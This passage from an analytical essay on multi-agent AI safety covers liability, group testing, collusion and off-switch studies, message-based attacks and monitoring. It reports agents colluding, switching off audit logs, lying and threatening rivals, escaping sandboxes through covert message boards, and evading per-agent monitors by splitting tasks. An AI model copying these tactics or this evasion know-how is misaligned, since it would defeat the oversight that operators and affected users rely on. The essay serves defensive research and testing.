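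Liability in proportion to fault follows blameworthiness most closely, because a company can lower its share by running a cheap check. But dividing liability this way requires much better evidence. Srinivasan points out that companies often don't log what their agents pass to one another, so a victim can't show whose agent did what and a court has no basis for dividing the fault.

Legislators can also combine these rules or exempt some parties. One model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, allows courts to hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, with each party's share based on its contribution. Another of its model bills (2026) makes developers of the most advanced models strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, and exempts deployers, tool providers and users. That may suit a catastrophe that only the developer could have prevented.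 But in the refund case, a similar exemption would shield the company that set the payout target and skipped the check from liability.

For ordinary harms, it is probably best to hold the companies jointly liable to the victims, then divide the cost among them according to how much each is to blame. Friedenberg and Halpern similarly think that joint liability serves purposes other than measuring blame, and that blame matters when the company that paid tries to recover money from the others. Where the records don't show how to divide the cost, a presumption against the company that runs the orchestrator would give it a reason to keep better records.

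Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log at every handoff between agents, recording which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. A legislature could reinforce this by borrowing from the European rules on evidence. If a company couldn't produce its log of a handoff, the court would presume that its agent was at fault unless the company proved otherwise.

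## Test the group before it is deployed

The refund company could have found the problem before any customer lost money by running the whole group on old claims and checking whose valid claims it refused. Testing each worker separately would probably have missed it, because ranking customers and writing letters are ordinary tasks. A useful test should show whether the group behaves worse than its members would alone, and whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

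### The same task run three ways

The tester gives the same task to the same model in three arrangements: one agent, several agents that can't contact each other, and a group whose members communicate. Each arrangement gets the same total budget, for example in tokens.

The single agent shows what the model does when it can see the whole job. If it cheats customers as often as the group does, the cause is probably the model or the task, and reorganising the group won't help.

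The tester needs the independent agents as a comparison because a group gets more attempts than a single agent. Suppose a single agent cheats customers in 4% of runs. With five independent agents at that rate, at least one will cheat customers in 18% of runs (1 − 0.96⁵), without any communication. If the group cheats customers in 45% of runs, extra attempts could account for 18 percentage points, and the other 27 come from working as a group. It is better to measure the 18% than to calculate it, because agents with a fifth of the budget each may behave differently.

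The tester should combine the independent agents' results the same way the company would in deployment. If the company would adopt whichever plan saved the most money, the tester should also pick the independent plan that saves the most, because this rule favours the harshest plan.

A group differs from independent agents because its members talk to one another and because somebody has split the task among them. The tester can separate these effects by adding a version in which workers receive their assignments but can't contact one another.

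An experiment by Anthropic shows how hard it is to compare a group fairly with independent agents. A group of 45 agents shared a forum and looked for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects, and a separate agent judged which findings were valid and new. Running on Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 vulnerabilities with 27 million tokens, or about 10 per million, while independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million, or about 3 per million. But Anthropic had told the independent agents to search only each project's core code, and about half of the group's findings were elsewhere. Within the core code, the two methods needed a similar number of tokens per vulnerability.

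The experiment therefore gives little evidence that communication made the agents better at searching the same code. The two methods had only 12 findings in common, so the group found different things, but this may be because it was free to choose where to look. A comparison with independent agents that had the same freedom would have shown whether communication made the difference.

Communication can also make a group worse than one agent. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, for example in hiring. All four agents knew the facts that favoured the wrong option, but each fact that favoured the right one was known to only one agent. Across 400 episodes per model, groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on other models did so 17–36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. A single agent with all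 the facts was almost always right.

### Scoring outcomes and trajectories

A tester who scores only the final outcome can't tell a harmless group from one that tried to do harm and failed. A tester who scores only the trajectories misses joint misbehaviour.

| | Reviewers flag at least one trajectory | Reviewers flag no trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outcome | Misconduct that per-instance oversight could catch | Joint misbehaviour |
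| Harmless outcome | An attempt that failed or that the agents abandoned | No sign of a problem |

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models for collusion and found that what agents say often differs from what they do. The agents had to divide up work, such as software jobs or hospital patient transfers, in the way that was best for the whole group. The researchers gave two of the agents a private channel, without suggesting that they collude. They then used a model to judge the agents' messages and a formula to measure how far the agents' choices departed from the group's interest.

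Most models colluded to some degree. But agents often planned to collude and then chose actions that weren't collusive, which the paper calls "collusion on paper". A tester who read only the messages would have overestimated the harm.

Some of this collusion looks like ordinary cooperation. In one of the paper's examples, an agent uses the private channel to claim a poster-copying job and suggests that the two of them avoid duplicating work. Agents can also depart from the group's interest by mistake. The fairest baseline is the same agents doing the same task without the private channel.

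A final score can also hide harm that agents later undid. In the conflict between three agents that had to rewrite one program in different languages, Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. But in some of the Mythos 5 episodes that ended peacefully, one agent had first locked the others out and later let them back in.

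In some truces, the agents also ignored what the users had asked for. In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents held a performance contest between their versions, and the losers gave up their instructions. The agent writing in Rust looked for a contest that would seem neutral but Rust would probably win. The tester has to decide beforehand whether a settlement like this counts as a success. I would count it as a failure unless the agents had asked a human first.

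### What to vary

The fight over languages came from conflicting instructions, which a tester can easily add to any task. A tester can change incentives just as easily. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) describes a simulated software release in which agents had to keep audit logging on. They switched it off in 40% of decisions when they had an incentive to, 13% under neutral conditions and 10% under pressure.

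Roles may matter less than one would expect. Anthropic had groups of agents build a fantasy game for 12 hours with no set roles, with assigned teams, or with one agent as chief executive, and the choice of structure made little difference. Group size mattered more. As the groups grew from 10 agents to 80, they merged a smaller share of their proposed code changes, and that share fell steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Testing 10 agents may therefore be a poor way to predict how 80 will behave once deployed.

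The tester should also change who can talk to whom. In the pricing game described earlier, Anthropic removed the sellers' private channel and still saw matching prices, which it counts as collusion. Matching prices are harder to interpret than an explicit agreement, because sellers with identical costs should also reach the same price when they compete fiercely. They suggest collusion only if they are well above cost, and Anthropic doesn't report the prices. A version in which sellers couldn't see each other's prices would show what copies of the model charge by default.

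Finally, the tester can compromise one member. In another experiment by Anthropic, an agent relied on four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by comparing them, but it wasn't warned that a scout might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

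A compromised member can disrupt a group without lying about facts. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), researchers replaced one agent in a scheduling group with one that replied promptly but always had an excuse. The group often postponed the meeting beyond the requested week because the task didn't specify how many members were enough to go ahead.

### How many runs

Agents in the same run influence one another, so a run with 80 agents counts as only one observation of the group. If a tester sees no harm in 20 runs, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 14%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 runs without harm.

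Comparing two arrangements also takes many runs. If one agent does harm in 10% of runs and the group in 20%, the tester needs about 200 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This is expensive when a run takes hours. Testers can save money by restoring promising runs to the point just before a dangerous decision and repeating only the last part, although the results then apply only to groups that reach that point.

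### Groups less ethical than their own model

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with groups on 12 tasks where the profitable choice conflicted with the ethical one. Ten tasks asked for a consulting proposal and were based on US enforcement actions. One asked how a regional bank could increase its profits, which Countrywide Financial had done through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks asked for software: a news recommender for a site where false articles got more views, and a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

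The groups' solutions were more profitable and less ethical than those of single agents. On the consulting tasks, single agents running on Claude Opus 4.1 scored 2.92 points higher for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7, partly because they refused more often and a refusal got a perfect ethics score. With refusals excluded, the gap was 2.27 points. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from groups also preferred the single agents' proposals, giving them an average score of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for the groups' proposals.

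Splitting the task seems to be one cause. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, did their part without considering ethics. Single agents building the news recommender usually added fixed rules against misinformation, but groups almost never did.

The groups also failed to correct themselves. When an agent raised an ethical concern by email, colleagues ignored it and then stopped including that agent in their messages. In a software run, one agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation, and a second agent approved it despite having written a more balanced version. Adding a reviewer may therefore do little good if the reviewer only checks that the code runs.

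The effect depends heavily on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale for the consulting tasks and almost disappeared for the sepsis task. On the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved better than Opus 4.1 both alone and in a group, but the gap stayed the same. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored badly in both arrangements, and GPT-5-mini's groups had trouble sending emails in the right format.

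The structure of the group mattered less. Across 90 randomly generated organisations of 3 to 16 agents, hierarchies and flat groups produced broadly similar results.

The study did not compare groups with independent agents given the same total budget. Groups tried a wider range of solutions on the software tasks, so extra attempts might explain part of the gap there, but they wouldn't explain why agents excluded colleagues who objected. The study is good evidence that safety training on single agents does not reliably carry over to groups, but its rates apply to models that newer ones have surpassed.

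### Agents that would each wait for approval

Developers want agents to be corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct them or switch them off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that two agents that are each corrigible alone can stop being corrigible when they are together.

The argument extends a model with one agent, which can act immediately, wait for a human's decision, or switch itself off. If the agent is unsure whether the action is good, it has a reason to wait, because the human will probably block a bad one. But the human sometimes makes mistakes, so an agent that is confident enough that the action is good will act without asking.

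Suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, but is very uncertain about both values. If both campaigns run, they share one budget. The table shows what the first agent expects from each choice.

| First agent's choice | Second agent is off | Second agent waits | Second agent launches |
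|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0.48 | 0.41 | −0.10 |
| Wait | 0.49 | 0.39 | −0.18 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0.01 | −0.48 |

If the second agent is off, the first prefers to wait for the manager's approval. If the second waits, the first does slightly better by launching, because waiting would let the manager run only the second agent's campaign, which the first expects to lose money. Once the first launches, the second prefers to launch too, for the same reason. Both campaigns then go ahead without approval, although each agent would have asked for it if the other had been off.

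This can't happen when the value of both actions together is simply the sum of their separate values. The other agent's action then adds the same amount to each of the first agent's options, so it doesn't affect the choice. Interactions between the actions break this result. In the model, an agent waits if the value it expects its action to add, μ, satisfies

−σ²/(2β) ≤ μ ≤ σ²/(2β)

where σ measures the agent's uncertainty and β how erratic it thinks the human is. If both equal 1, the limit is 0.5, so an agent that expects to add 0.4 will wait. Now suppose that doing both actions produces a bonus of 0.15. If the other agent acts, the first agent expects to add 0.55, and it acts without approval.

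The proof concerns idealised agents that calculate expected values, decide simultaneously and can't communicate. In the advertising example, each agent was barely corrigible even on its own, since waiting beat launching by only 0.01. The result also depends on agents doubting the human's judgement. If the manager never made a mistake, waiting would always be at least as good as launching.

Even so, the argument suggests a test that developers could run on real models. An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues gives an example of two nations' cyber-defence agents, where each does better to wait if it expects the other to wait, and to act if it expects the other to act. In half of the runs, a tester could tell agents that a peer will probably wait, and in the other half that it will probably go ahead, then compare how often the agents ask for approval.

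### Attacks through the agents' messages

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) attacked the messages that agents use to coordinate in three popular frameworks for building groups of agents. They placed a false error report in a web page or file, and the agent that read it passed the report to the orchestrator. The orchestrator trusted the report because it came from one of its own workers, and had another worker run the attacker's code.

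The attack worked in 45–64% of runs on average with a malicious web page, depending on the setup. Older attacks, which only planted instructions in the page, worked at most 1% of the time. Groups using GPT-4o never executed the code when a user openly asked them to, but did so in 58–90% of runs when the false report led them to.

A refusal by one member didn't always protect the group. In one trial, a coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the agent that read files wrote some and added a warning not to run it. A third agent then ran it. The models are obsolete, and Triedman and colleagues tested each combination of settings only ten times, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. An orchestrator that trusts whatever its workers report would still be a weakness in a group of newer models.

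Testing a group with attacks designed for single models can make it look safer than it is. *Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes attempts to make seven types of worker reveal their hidden instructions. In most cases, two older attack methods got the coordinator to call the intended worker no more than 30% of the time. A method trained to get past the coordinator did better against every type of worker. Testers should therefore record whether each attack reached its target, so that they don't count undelivered attacks as ones the worker resisted.

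*MAStrike* (2026) covers an attacker who already controls some members of the group. The attacker can't control the agent that holds the dangerous tool and has to influence it through the other agents' messages. The method ranks members by Shapley value to choose which ones to compromise. A deployer could use the same ranking to decide which members to protect most.

### How easily bad behaviour spreads

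An agent may rarely think of a harmful shortcut but readily follow one that is already part of another agent's plan. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore separates how often agents start such behaviour, how often others adopt it, and how often they notice and stop. A test in which every agent starts without a harmful plan may never reach the adoption stage. The tester can instead start one agent with the plan already under way and see what the others do.

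Some studies suggest that once a group of agents changes its opinion, the change can be hard to reverse. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), researchers added stubborn agents to a population of 50 ordinary ones. On one question, 35 stubborn agents changed the group's opinion, and it stayed changed after the researchers removed them. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same pattern, in which an established belief was harder to dislodge than to prevent. These experiments concern opinions, though, and 35 stubborn agents would make up 41% of the combined group.

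The most reassuring results come from Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*. They used an automated search to find wording for ideas that agents would adopt and pass on, then gave it to one of six agents working on a shared coding project. The ideas ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over humans. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Even with Gemini, only 1 of 20 runs led to agents probing the cloud system they were running on.

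Messages that asked for a specific action spread better. The researchers arranged agents in a chain, where each met the next briefly and kept only its files afterwards. Agents passed the message on 55% of the time if they had saved it in the file that holds their core instructions, and 17% if they had saved it elsewhere. At 55%, a message could keep spreading if each agent met just two others. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku 4.5 in this test, so a more capable model isn't necessarily safer.

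A short paragraph warning agents about self-spreading ideas stopped the spread almost completely, even when the researchers searched for wording that would overcome the warning. Warned agents sometimes persuaded infected ones to delete the message. Agents with a task to do were also harder to infect than idle ones. Papadopoulos and colleagues then imitated Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could not get ordinary messages to spread there. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts to spread such messages but no sign that any had spread very successfully.

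This is good evidence that deliberately contagious messages are easy to limit at present, but weaker evidence that the same is true of ideas that help an agent with its own task. In the July attack on Hugging Face, stuck agents had a reason to accept what their peers offered, and a warning about self-spreading ideas might not have seemed relevant. Anderson suggests that the reassuring results may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would emerge in a real group.

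Making agents more suspicious can also make them reject useful information. An agent that never accepts what its peers tell it would resist every harmful idea, but it would also ignore the one peer that has the decisive fact. A tester who adds a warning should therefore check that the group can still share information.

### What system cards contain

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests. In late August 2026, Anderson found very little in these cards about groups of agents. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 had some basic tests of what agents could do together. The only other multi-agent test in any card was Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses.

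That one test was useful. After Anthropic had trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in the simulation. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to this training and to training on business tasks. Anderson reports that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8's training. But a competitive simulation can't show how a group behaves when its members are supposed to cooperate, as they are in most coding groups.

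Developers can't test every group that customers will build. They could still publish results for a few standard ones, such as an orchestrator with several workers, alongside the results for a single agent. Deployers would then have to test only what their own arrangement adds.

### How tests mislead

Researchers often create the condition they want to study. Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which profit conflicted with ethics, and Nakamura and colleagues supplied the private channel. Their results show what groups do under those conditions, which may be rare in ordinary work.

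An undemanding scenario can mislead in the other direction, by understating the risk. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* reports that agents required to keep logging turned on broke that rule in 503 of 2,400 decisions (21%). In a second task, agents could approve refunds and other requests only after an independent desk had confirmed the necessary checks, and none of 1,800 decisions broke that rule. A tester who ran only the second task would have had no reason to expect the violations in the first.

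Models may also behave differently if they suspect they are being tested. Nakamura and colleagues tried to make their scenarios less recognisable but did not directly measure suspicion. The problem may be worse in groups, because one suspicious agent can tell the others. If each of ten agents independently has a 10% chance of suspecting a test, at least one will do so in about 65% of runs. A group might then look safer than a single agent only because it is better at recognising tests. Counting the runs that contain any mention of a test in each of the three arrangements would help reveal this.

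Finally, a single score doesn't show which interaction went wrong. In the logging task, researchers analysed 485 violations to find the messages that caused them. In 61%, the causes were redundant, like the two senders in the refund case. When the researchers retested the agents without the sets of messages their method selected, the violation rate fell from 98% to 9%. It fell only to 49% when they removed the same number of messages, chosen by how much each mattered individually.

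## Monitor across agents in operation

No test covers everything a group of agents will do with real customers, so a deployer also has to monitor the group in operation. A monitor has less information than an investigator because it has to assess the agents while they are still running, often before the harm is complete and without knowing which agents are acting together. The main design choice is how much activity the monitor should assess at once.

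### From a single action to a shared environment

The table shows what each choice could catch in the refund case.

| Unit | What it could catch | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | An email to a forbidden address | Harm that depends on context | Huge numbers of judgements, each of which can be a false alarm |
| One trajectory | C1 refusing claims marked "valid" | C2's refusals, which look routine | Reading every trajectory in full |
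| A tree of delegated tasks | The ranking becoming the list of people to refuse | Agents that meet outside the tree | Reliable links from each assignment to its parent |
| An account over time | The company running the same scheme every week | Someone who uses several accounts | Storing and rereading a user's history |
| A shared environment | Workers passing notes through a common folder | Channels that nobody listed | Telling messages apart from ordinary traffic |

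Anderson notes that in experiments, monitoring each trajectory separately fails when someone spreads a harmful task across agents. In August 2026, he believed that every current monitoring protocol monitored trajectories separately.

Judging small units produces many false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions, about 18% of harmless trajectories with 200 actions will have at least one flag (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰).

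*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that averaging over a team conceals one member's odd behaviour. If one agent in a team of 20 starts reading four times as many customer files as usual, the team's average rises by only 15%, which could easily be mistaken for a busy day. A deployer that starts monitoring teams should therefore keep the measurements for each agent too.

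### Carrying the goal and identity down the tree

To judge a tree of tasks, the monitor needs a record of what each task is for. When an orchestrator starts a worker, the software can attach a label to the assignment that lists the user's original request, the person or company behind that request, and the agent that delegated the work. If the worker starts workers of its own, they inherit the label. Before an agent takes any important action, the monitor compares the action with both the agent's immediate assignment and the original request.

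The software has to copy the original request word for word, because an orchestrator that writes a summary instead can leave out the harmful part. In the earlier experiment with 43 desktop tasks, even the full set of subtasks was a poor substitute for the user's instruction. That result concerns agents rather than monitors, but a monitor that sees only subtasks is missing the same information.

The label can be visible to the monitor but hidden from the worker, which avoids much of the conflict between telling workers the purpose of a job and limiting the information they receive. C2 could still see only a letter and a list of names, while the monitor could also see that the job was to cut refund payouts and check how the orchestrator had made the list.

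A label doesn't help if the user lies about the goal, as the GTG-1002 operators did. It can still help when agents take work from outside the tree. An agent attacking Hugging Face in July would still have carried a label listing its task as exploiting one test program, so the mismatch between the label and the agent's actions would have been obvious.

Labels may also not carry over from one company to another. Reid and colleagues point out that some failures between agents are beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls, and they list standards for agent identity among the missing infrastructure. Until such standards exist, a company that receives a request from another firm's agent often has to trust the stated purpose.

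### Judging a sequence of subtasks

A monitor can read subtasks in order and keep a short record of what has looked suspicious and why. After each subtask, it adds anything relevant to the record and raises an alert if the total suspicion passes a threshold.

Giving a monitor more history doesn't seem to be enough. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent spread a hidden side task across several proposed code changes. Monitors that were only shown more of the history missed it, and the only one that caught it tracked how suspicion built up. The paper also cites evidence that mixing in random harmless subtasks makes a split-up task harder to recognise.

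*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2025) tested a small, inexpensive model that judged each subtask together with those before it. The paper reports that this monitor defended successfully 93% of the time and still worked when random subtasks were added.

Weak clues have to overcome a very low starting probability. Suppose one task group in 100,000 is harmful, and a monitor sees six subtasks that are each twice as common in harmful groups as in harmless ones. Together they raise the odds of harm by a factor of 2⁶, or 64, to roughly 1 in 1,600. If each were ten times as common, the odds would be 10 to 1 in favour of harm. Both calculations assume that the clues are independent, which they often aren't. In a legitimate security test, for example, all six subtasks will look suspicious for the same innocent reason.

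### Summarising in layers

A large group of agents produces more text than any model can read at once, so a monitor can summarise it in stages. One model summarises each trajectory, another combines the summaries for each task tree, and a third looks for patterns across trees. A reviewer who finds something odd in the highest-level summary can trace it back to the original records. *Monitoring Computer Use via Hierarchical Summarization* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a method like this, intended partly to catch misuse that is apparent only in the aggregate, such as running a click farm.

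A hundred trajectories of a million tokens each come to 100 million tokens, but a hundred summaries of 1,000 tokens each fit in a single context. Summarizing each trajectory first therefore makes joint review possible, though it still takes a lot of compute because some model has to read all 100 million tokens once to write the summaries.

A summary may leave out a detail that looks unimportant by itself. For example, "Ranked customers for the service team" is a fair summary of Worker A's trajectory, but it omits the only odd thing about the ranking, that the customers least likely to complain came first. Recording the same information for every agent should reduce this problem. Each summary could include which data the agent used, what it produced and by what criterion, who received the result, and which people it affected. The next model could then match Worker A's output to the senders'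 input.

### Watching the places where agents can meet

Agents that nobody connected can communicate only through a resource they share, such as a package service, a code repository, a cache or a public website. To monitor this, a deployer lists every resource that one agent can write to and another can read, records how each is normally used, and investigates departures from that use.

Agents install software from a package service and have little reason to write to it, so normal use is easy to describe. OpenAI says the first known case of its agents writing an arbitrary file to its service was on April 20, almost twelve weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. An alert on any write by an agent would probably have been easy to set up at that stage and raised fairly few false alarms. Making the service read-only for agents would have been better, though agents later found ways around some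 of its restrictions.

Scanning file contents isn't enough. The July message board stored its messages in folder names, and OpenAI describes agents writing messages into web addresses, in a hypothetical example it calls highly representative of what it saw in training. Tracking which agents read and write to the same places is more robust than searching for particular words. If agents with unrelated tasks keep opening the same obscure folder, that deserves attention even when nobody can decipher its name.

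OpenAI is also adding tripwires that rely on deception. A typical one is a fake credential left where no legitimate task would need it, so any attempt to use it is a strong sign of trouble. Tripwires give few false alarms, but they catch only agents that look where the tripwires are placed.

OpenAI trains agents to work together through an official collaboration tool, so communication between agents is not misconduct in itself. It is more useful to distinguish communication through that tool from communication through any other channel. OpenAI's new framework for escalating incidents will cover unauthorised coordination across agents or across runs, so that staff know what to do when they find it.

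### Linking agents that have no parent in common

The hardest case is an attacker who splits a job among several accounts, leaving no tree to follow and perhaps no shared resource that the defender can see. Comparing every trajectory with every other doesn't scale, since a thousand trajectories make 499,500 pairs and a million make about 500 billion. Checking pairs may not be enough anyway, because the refund harm needed a plan, a ranking and a sender. A thousand trajectories contain about 166 million groups of three.

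Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, avoid most of these comparisons by grouping similar requests as they arrive. The system works as follows:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each request, together with its context, a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. The system converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It compares this with the centre of each existing cluster, then adds the request to the nearest one or starts a new cluster if none is close.
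3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious requests and discards duplicates.
4. If the new request is fairly suspicious alone, or if the highest scores in the cluster add up to more than a threshold, another model reads the request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to block it.

With 50 clusters, a thousand requests need at most 50,000 comparisons in the second step. Adding up only the highest scores also prevents an attacker from diluting the total with harmless requests. About 99% of requests never reach the slow final step, so most users notice no delay.

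The researchers tested this by hiding distributed hacking attempts in records of ordinary coding agents and web chats. An attempt counted as caught if the monitor blocked at least one of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor that links accounts | Standard monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Catches 81.1–87.2%, wrongly blocks 2.35–3.09% | Catches 75.0%, wrongly blocks 2.72% |
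| 100, stricter setting | Catches 65.8%, wrongly blocks 1.47% | Catches 55%, wrongly blocks 1.47% |
| 100, looser setting | Catches 85.0%, wrongly blocks 4.30% | Catches 85.0%, wrongly blocks 9.01% |

Linking accounts clearly helps, but less than one might expect. In a separate comparison, the standard monitor caught only about 20% of distributed attacks, although it caught nearly all attacks that split a task within one conversation. Its detection rate is higher in the table partly because an attack there counts as caught if a single fragment looks suspicious.

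Earlier detection may be the greater benefit. At the looser setting, 99% of attacks had been caught or had ended within 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor. An attacker could therefore be caught while still gaining access rather than after finishing.

Six people then spent two months attacking the system with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that changing file names and vocabulary could split one attack across several clusters, so Brown and colleagues now compare each request with a set of related clusters. Some attackers planted fake approvals in the text to mislead the final model. The system caught 528 of 644 such sessions (82%). It also caught ordinary attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards, because attackers tend to reuse the same tricks from different accounts.

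### A thousand false alarms for ten real ones

The experiment had at most 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and the advantage of linking accounts shrank as that number grew. Real services are likely to have far more harmless conversations for each harmful one. Suppose a company runs a million task groups, of which 10 are harmful, and its monitor is much better than any in the table above, catching 95% of harmful groups and wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless ones.

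- Harmful groups caught: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- Harmless groups flagged: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The monitor raises about 1,000 false alarms and 9 or 10 true ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. At 15 minutes per alarm, a person would need about 250 hours to check them all. Half of the alarms would be real if the monitor wrongly flagged only about one harmless group in 100,000. At the 1.47% rate in the table, 14,700 out of a million harmless conversations would be wrongly blocked.

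Companies can reduce the burden by having a stronger monitor check whatever the first one flags. If the stronger monitor clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones, people are left with about 10 false alarms and 8 or 9 real ones, which is manageable. But this works only if the two monitors make different mistakes. If both flag every security test, the second will confirm most of the first one's false alarms.

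The figures also show why a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. A monitor that flags everything catches every attack.

### OpenAI's test after the fact

OpenAI had monitors that read chains of thought in many of its training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents. OpenAI says the monitors did not run on the evaluations that led to the July break-in. Anderson describes the monitoring as intentionally disabled for those evaluations.

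After the incident, OpenAI ran its monitors on the recorded trajectories and found them very effective. It says its currently deployed system would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. If the breach began when agents first extracted data from Hugging Face, early on July 11, the alert would have come by early July 10, before any agent had posted Hugging Face credentials. The alert would therefore have been about the message board or the agents' escape onto the internet, and the attack could still have been prevented.

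The agents stated openly what they were doing, which supports per-instance oversight. One wrote in its chain of thought, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." A monitor could see from that trajectory alone that the agent had left its task. OpenAI also tested its "auto-review" system, in which another model checks actions that need special permission. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each trajectory tested, so the attack could be detected even from single actions.

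Large groups can be easier to detect when every member's record contains evidence. A monitor with only a 1% chance of noticing each of 700 attackers would have a 99.9% chance of noticing at least one, if its misses were independent. Noticing one is enough to start an investigation, but working out who led the attack requires the joint record.

The same reasoning fails for the refund case. C2 did not know that it was refusing valid claims, so it could not write that down, and a closer reading of its chain of thought would not reveal it. Per-instance monitoring can be enough when agents know they are misbehaving, say so in their reasoning, and a monitor reads that reasoning. The July agents met the first two conditions to an unusual degree.

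Hindsight further weakens OpenAI's claim. The company says it used what it learned from investigating the incident to improve its monitor specifically at catching the kinds of behaviour involved. If the deployed system includes those improvements, success on the July trajectories shows that the monitor would recognise a repeat of July, but is much weaker evidence that it would catch a different kind of incident. OpenAI itself expects that future incidents may not resemble this one.

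OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate. A system tuned to detect message boards and break-ins might page staff constantly during ordinary hacking tests, where nearly every agent tries to break into something. OpenAI could make the claim convincing by freezing the monitor's settings, running it on incidents not used to tune it, and counting its alerts over a few weeks of ordinary evaluations. Outsiders could also plant a few new kinds of misbehaviour without telling the team that runs the monitor.

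Running the monitor is still clearly better than leaving it off. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute also added real-time monitoring of its evaluations after its own incident.

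### Thirty minutes to pause

An alert does not prevent harm if the people who receive it let the agents continue. The June 27 alert described earlier came from a security tool that had detected agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that staff who knew about the message board still let the evaluation continue.

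OpenAI's most severe alerts page staff at any hour. Under a new rule, if the safety, security and research teams can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that such an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This shifts the burden of proof from those who want to stop the activity to those who want to continue it.

The June alert would have been a good test of the rule. The scan and the message board were real, so responders couldn't have called the alert a false positive, and the rule would have required them to pause if the system had rated the alert severe enough. The rule's wording leaves responders less room to judge that something is real but probably harmless, which seems to have been the mistake in June.

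Agents can still do a lot in half an hour. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something suspicious, so an hour could pass before a pause even if everyone meets their targets. At least 100 agents joined the July attack in its busiest hour. The delay would matter little with a day's warning, but it could be far too long if an agent already had working credentials. OpenAI is working on systems that stop an evaluation automatically when nobody answers a page, and eventually wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown.

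The rule also depends on the number of false alarms. If severe alerts are rare, pausing by default interrupts a few experiments. If they are frequent, staff will learn to dismiss them quickly, or the company will raise the threshold until they stop. OpenAI could publish how many severe alerts it receives, how many lead to a pause, and how many turn out to be real, so that outsiders could tell which is happening.

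### Monitors with the agents' own failings

A monitor is usually a language model, so it can share the weaknesses of the agents it watches. If a situation leads one copy of a model to think an attack is acceptable, another copy reading about the same situation may agree. The investigators of the July incident saw a mild version of this when GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the agents' perspective while reading trajectories that included its own.

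Sharing a model also makes the calculations above unreliable. The 99.9% chance of noticing at least one of 700 attackers assumed that the monitor missed each one independently, but a monitor that accepts an excuse from one agent will accept the same excuse from all the others.

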